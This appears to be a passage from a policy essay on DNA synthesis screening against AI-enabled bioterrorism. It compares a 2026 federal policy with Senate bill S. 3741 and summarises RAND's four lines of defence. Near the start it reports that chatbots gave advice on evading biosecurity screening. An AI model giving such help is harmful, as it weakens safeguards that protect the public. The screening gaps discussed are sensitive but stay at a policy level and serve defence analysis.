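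The check isn't completely independent of the model either, because the model may help users evade it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast interview, Guerra listed help with evading biosecurity controls as one of three main risks from AI in biology. Chatbots gave some advice of this kind in the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT.

Some suppliers do not screen at all. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), an article for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030: more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers, and 90% of providers recognising sequences of concern in realistic tests.

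Even these goals would leave a substantial gap. Suppose that 80% of suppliers screen, that 90% of those recognise a given dangerous order, and that an attacker picks suppliers at random. Each order then has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being stopped. With three orders to three suppliers, the chances are:

- at least one supplier fills the order: 1 − 0.72³ ≈ 63%
- at least one supplier catches it: 1 − 0.28³ ≈ 98%

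Refusing an order would often fail to keep the material from this attacker, but also reporting it would almost always give the authorities a lead. Real suppliers differ greatly in size, so the share of companies that screen may not match the share of orders they check. Monrad and colleagues also want policies to make it hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

Dangerous sequences don't always resemble known ones. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms. CSIS thought this was well beyond AI systems at the time. But according to RAND's podcast, scientists showed in 2026 that AI models could design entirely new viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

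Suppliers can respond by screening for what a sequence does instead of what it looks like. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October that a federal standard was about to require this, but that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

A DNA sequence alone may not reveal a customer's intentions. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, therefore propose that design software keep a signed record of how each sequence was produced, which suppliers could ask to see. They warn that this would burden some researchers more than others and that institutions have little capacity to review the records. Someone with an altered open-weight design tool could presumably leave out the record, so suppliers would have to examine orders without one more closely. That would also delay orders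 from honest customers with older software.

### The federal policy and S. 3741

On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening rules with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, describes how the policy works and whom it leaves out. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

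The main alternative is a U.S. Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee.

| | Federal policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
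| What suppliers check | Orders and customers | Orders and customers |
| How officials verify it | Tests of suppliers and their screening software | Audits and test orders at random intervals |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding, and up to five years without eligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Status | In full force from October 2027 | Not passed by 12 November 2026 |

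A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy would stop such a person only if suppliers screened all their customers. NTI notes that nothing requires them to. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy.

S. 3741 would cover private buyers. The commerce secretary would have a year to write the rules and would have to review them at least every two years. The bill would also create a confidential system for spotting orders split between several suppliers, which no supplier could easily detect alone.

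It would still not cover sales outside the United States. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to foreign customers of American suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread because foreign suppliers want access to the American market, and points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. That is plausible for large exporters, but a small foreign supplier without American customers would have no such incentive.

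The bill would let suppliers offer faster reviews to universities and other institutions with a good record, and skip customer checks for clearly harmless products. But it would not require faster reviews, and it sets no limit on how long a check may take. A new company or an independent researcher might therefore wait longer than a university laboratory. Monrad and colleagues include cheap and easy access for legitimate customers among their goals, so a system that stopped attackers by delaying everyone would not meet them.

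DNA suppliers seem willing to accept these rules. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists the suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's supporters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which also welcomed the bill, says that many leading American firms already apply the bill's standards. For those firms, a law would add little cost and would require cheaper rivals to screen too. Their support is good evidence that screening is workable, but Hopkins warns that the industry could gain too much influence over the rules.

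The text of the bill gives no evidence that any of the chatbot studies prompted it. The bill does not mention AI, and the earlier studies it refers to concern gaps in government oversight. It also describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader strategy.

The House has a related bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and get the combined version passed early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so if neither passes by early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

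### RAND's four lines of defence

In August 2026, RAND (2026) proposed a strategy of nine measures, one of which was screening. Guerra and her colleagues planned for an event at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. They therefore focused mainly on diseases that spread from person to person, rather than attacks like the 2001 anthrax letters.

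The nine measures form four lines of defence. The table combines RAND's broad judgements about attackers with inferences about what open weights change.

| Line of defence | Measures | A lone attacker | A state programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to information and AI tools | 3 | Might fail here, unless an open model already provides enough | Could probably get past |
| Limit access to materials | 1 | Might fail here | Could probably get past |
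| Detect misuse early | 2 | Could hide model use by running a downloaded model, but would still have to buy materials | Could hide much of its work, at some risk of exposure |
| Respond quickly and trace the attacker | 3 | Might not care about being caught | Might decide that an attack was not worth it |

Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises RAND's findings, says that well-resourced groups such as states "might be immune to access controls". A state can make its own DNA and train its own scientists. RAND hopes that good vaccines and outbreak response would make an attack less effective, and that reliable tracing would make it more dangerous for the attacker. This seems reasonable for a government that fears retaliation, but a doomsday cult might be as patient as a state and not fear retaliation.

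Public weights weaken detection more than the screening of DNA orders. RAND wants companies and agencies to share warning signs, because someone who tries several models and contacts several suppliers may look harmless to each of them. If that person runs one downloaded model at home, companies can't see how the model is used, but the purchases remain visible if suppliers report them.

RAND also recommends protecting some biological data and design tools, many of which are now freely available. Axios notes that this could slow scientific progress. Guerra's answer is tiered access, in which only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. She cites existing systems for sharing human genome data as a precedent. Such systems can protect new datasets, but not those that people have already downloaded.

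### How much downstream controls can carry

The main objection to relying on screening and other downstream controls is that better models could overwhelm them. Suppose ten groups try to obtain a dangerous sequence in a decade and suppliers stop nine. If better models encourage 100 groups to try and suppliers still stop 90%, ten will get through. Suppliers might also stop a smaller share if models help attackers disguise their orders. RAND concedes much of this, saying that no single safeguard is enough and that determined, well-resourced actors can get around barriers.

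People who prefer downstream controls can reply that restricting weights wouldn't be enough either, because attackers could use copies already in circulation and a state could train its own model. But a restriction might still reduce the number of people who try.

In the same example, if filtering new models cut the attempts from 100 to 50, suppliers would let five through instead of ten. That probably overstates the benefit, because filtering would mostly stop the least skilled groups, many of which suppliers would have caught anyway. Combining measures helps most when they stop different people. This makes fast outbreak response valuable, since it limits the harm even from an attacker who has got past every other measure.

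Filtering has one timing advantage: a developer can filter the data for its next model without waiting for a law, though it has to decide before training begins. If Congress passes a screening law in early 2027 and the Commerce Department takes the full year to write the rules, the rules will not be ready until 2028. RAND warns that some of its other measures will take years to build.
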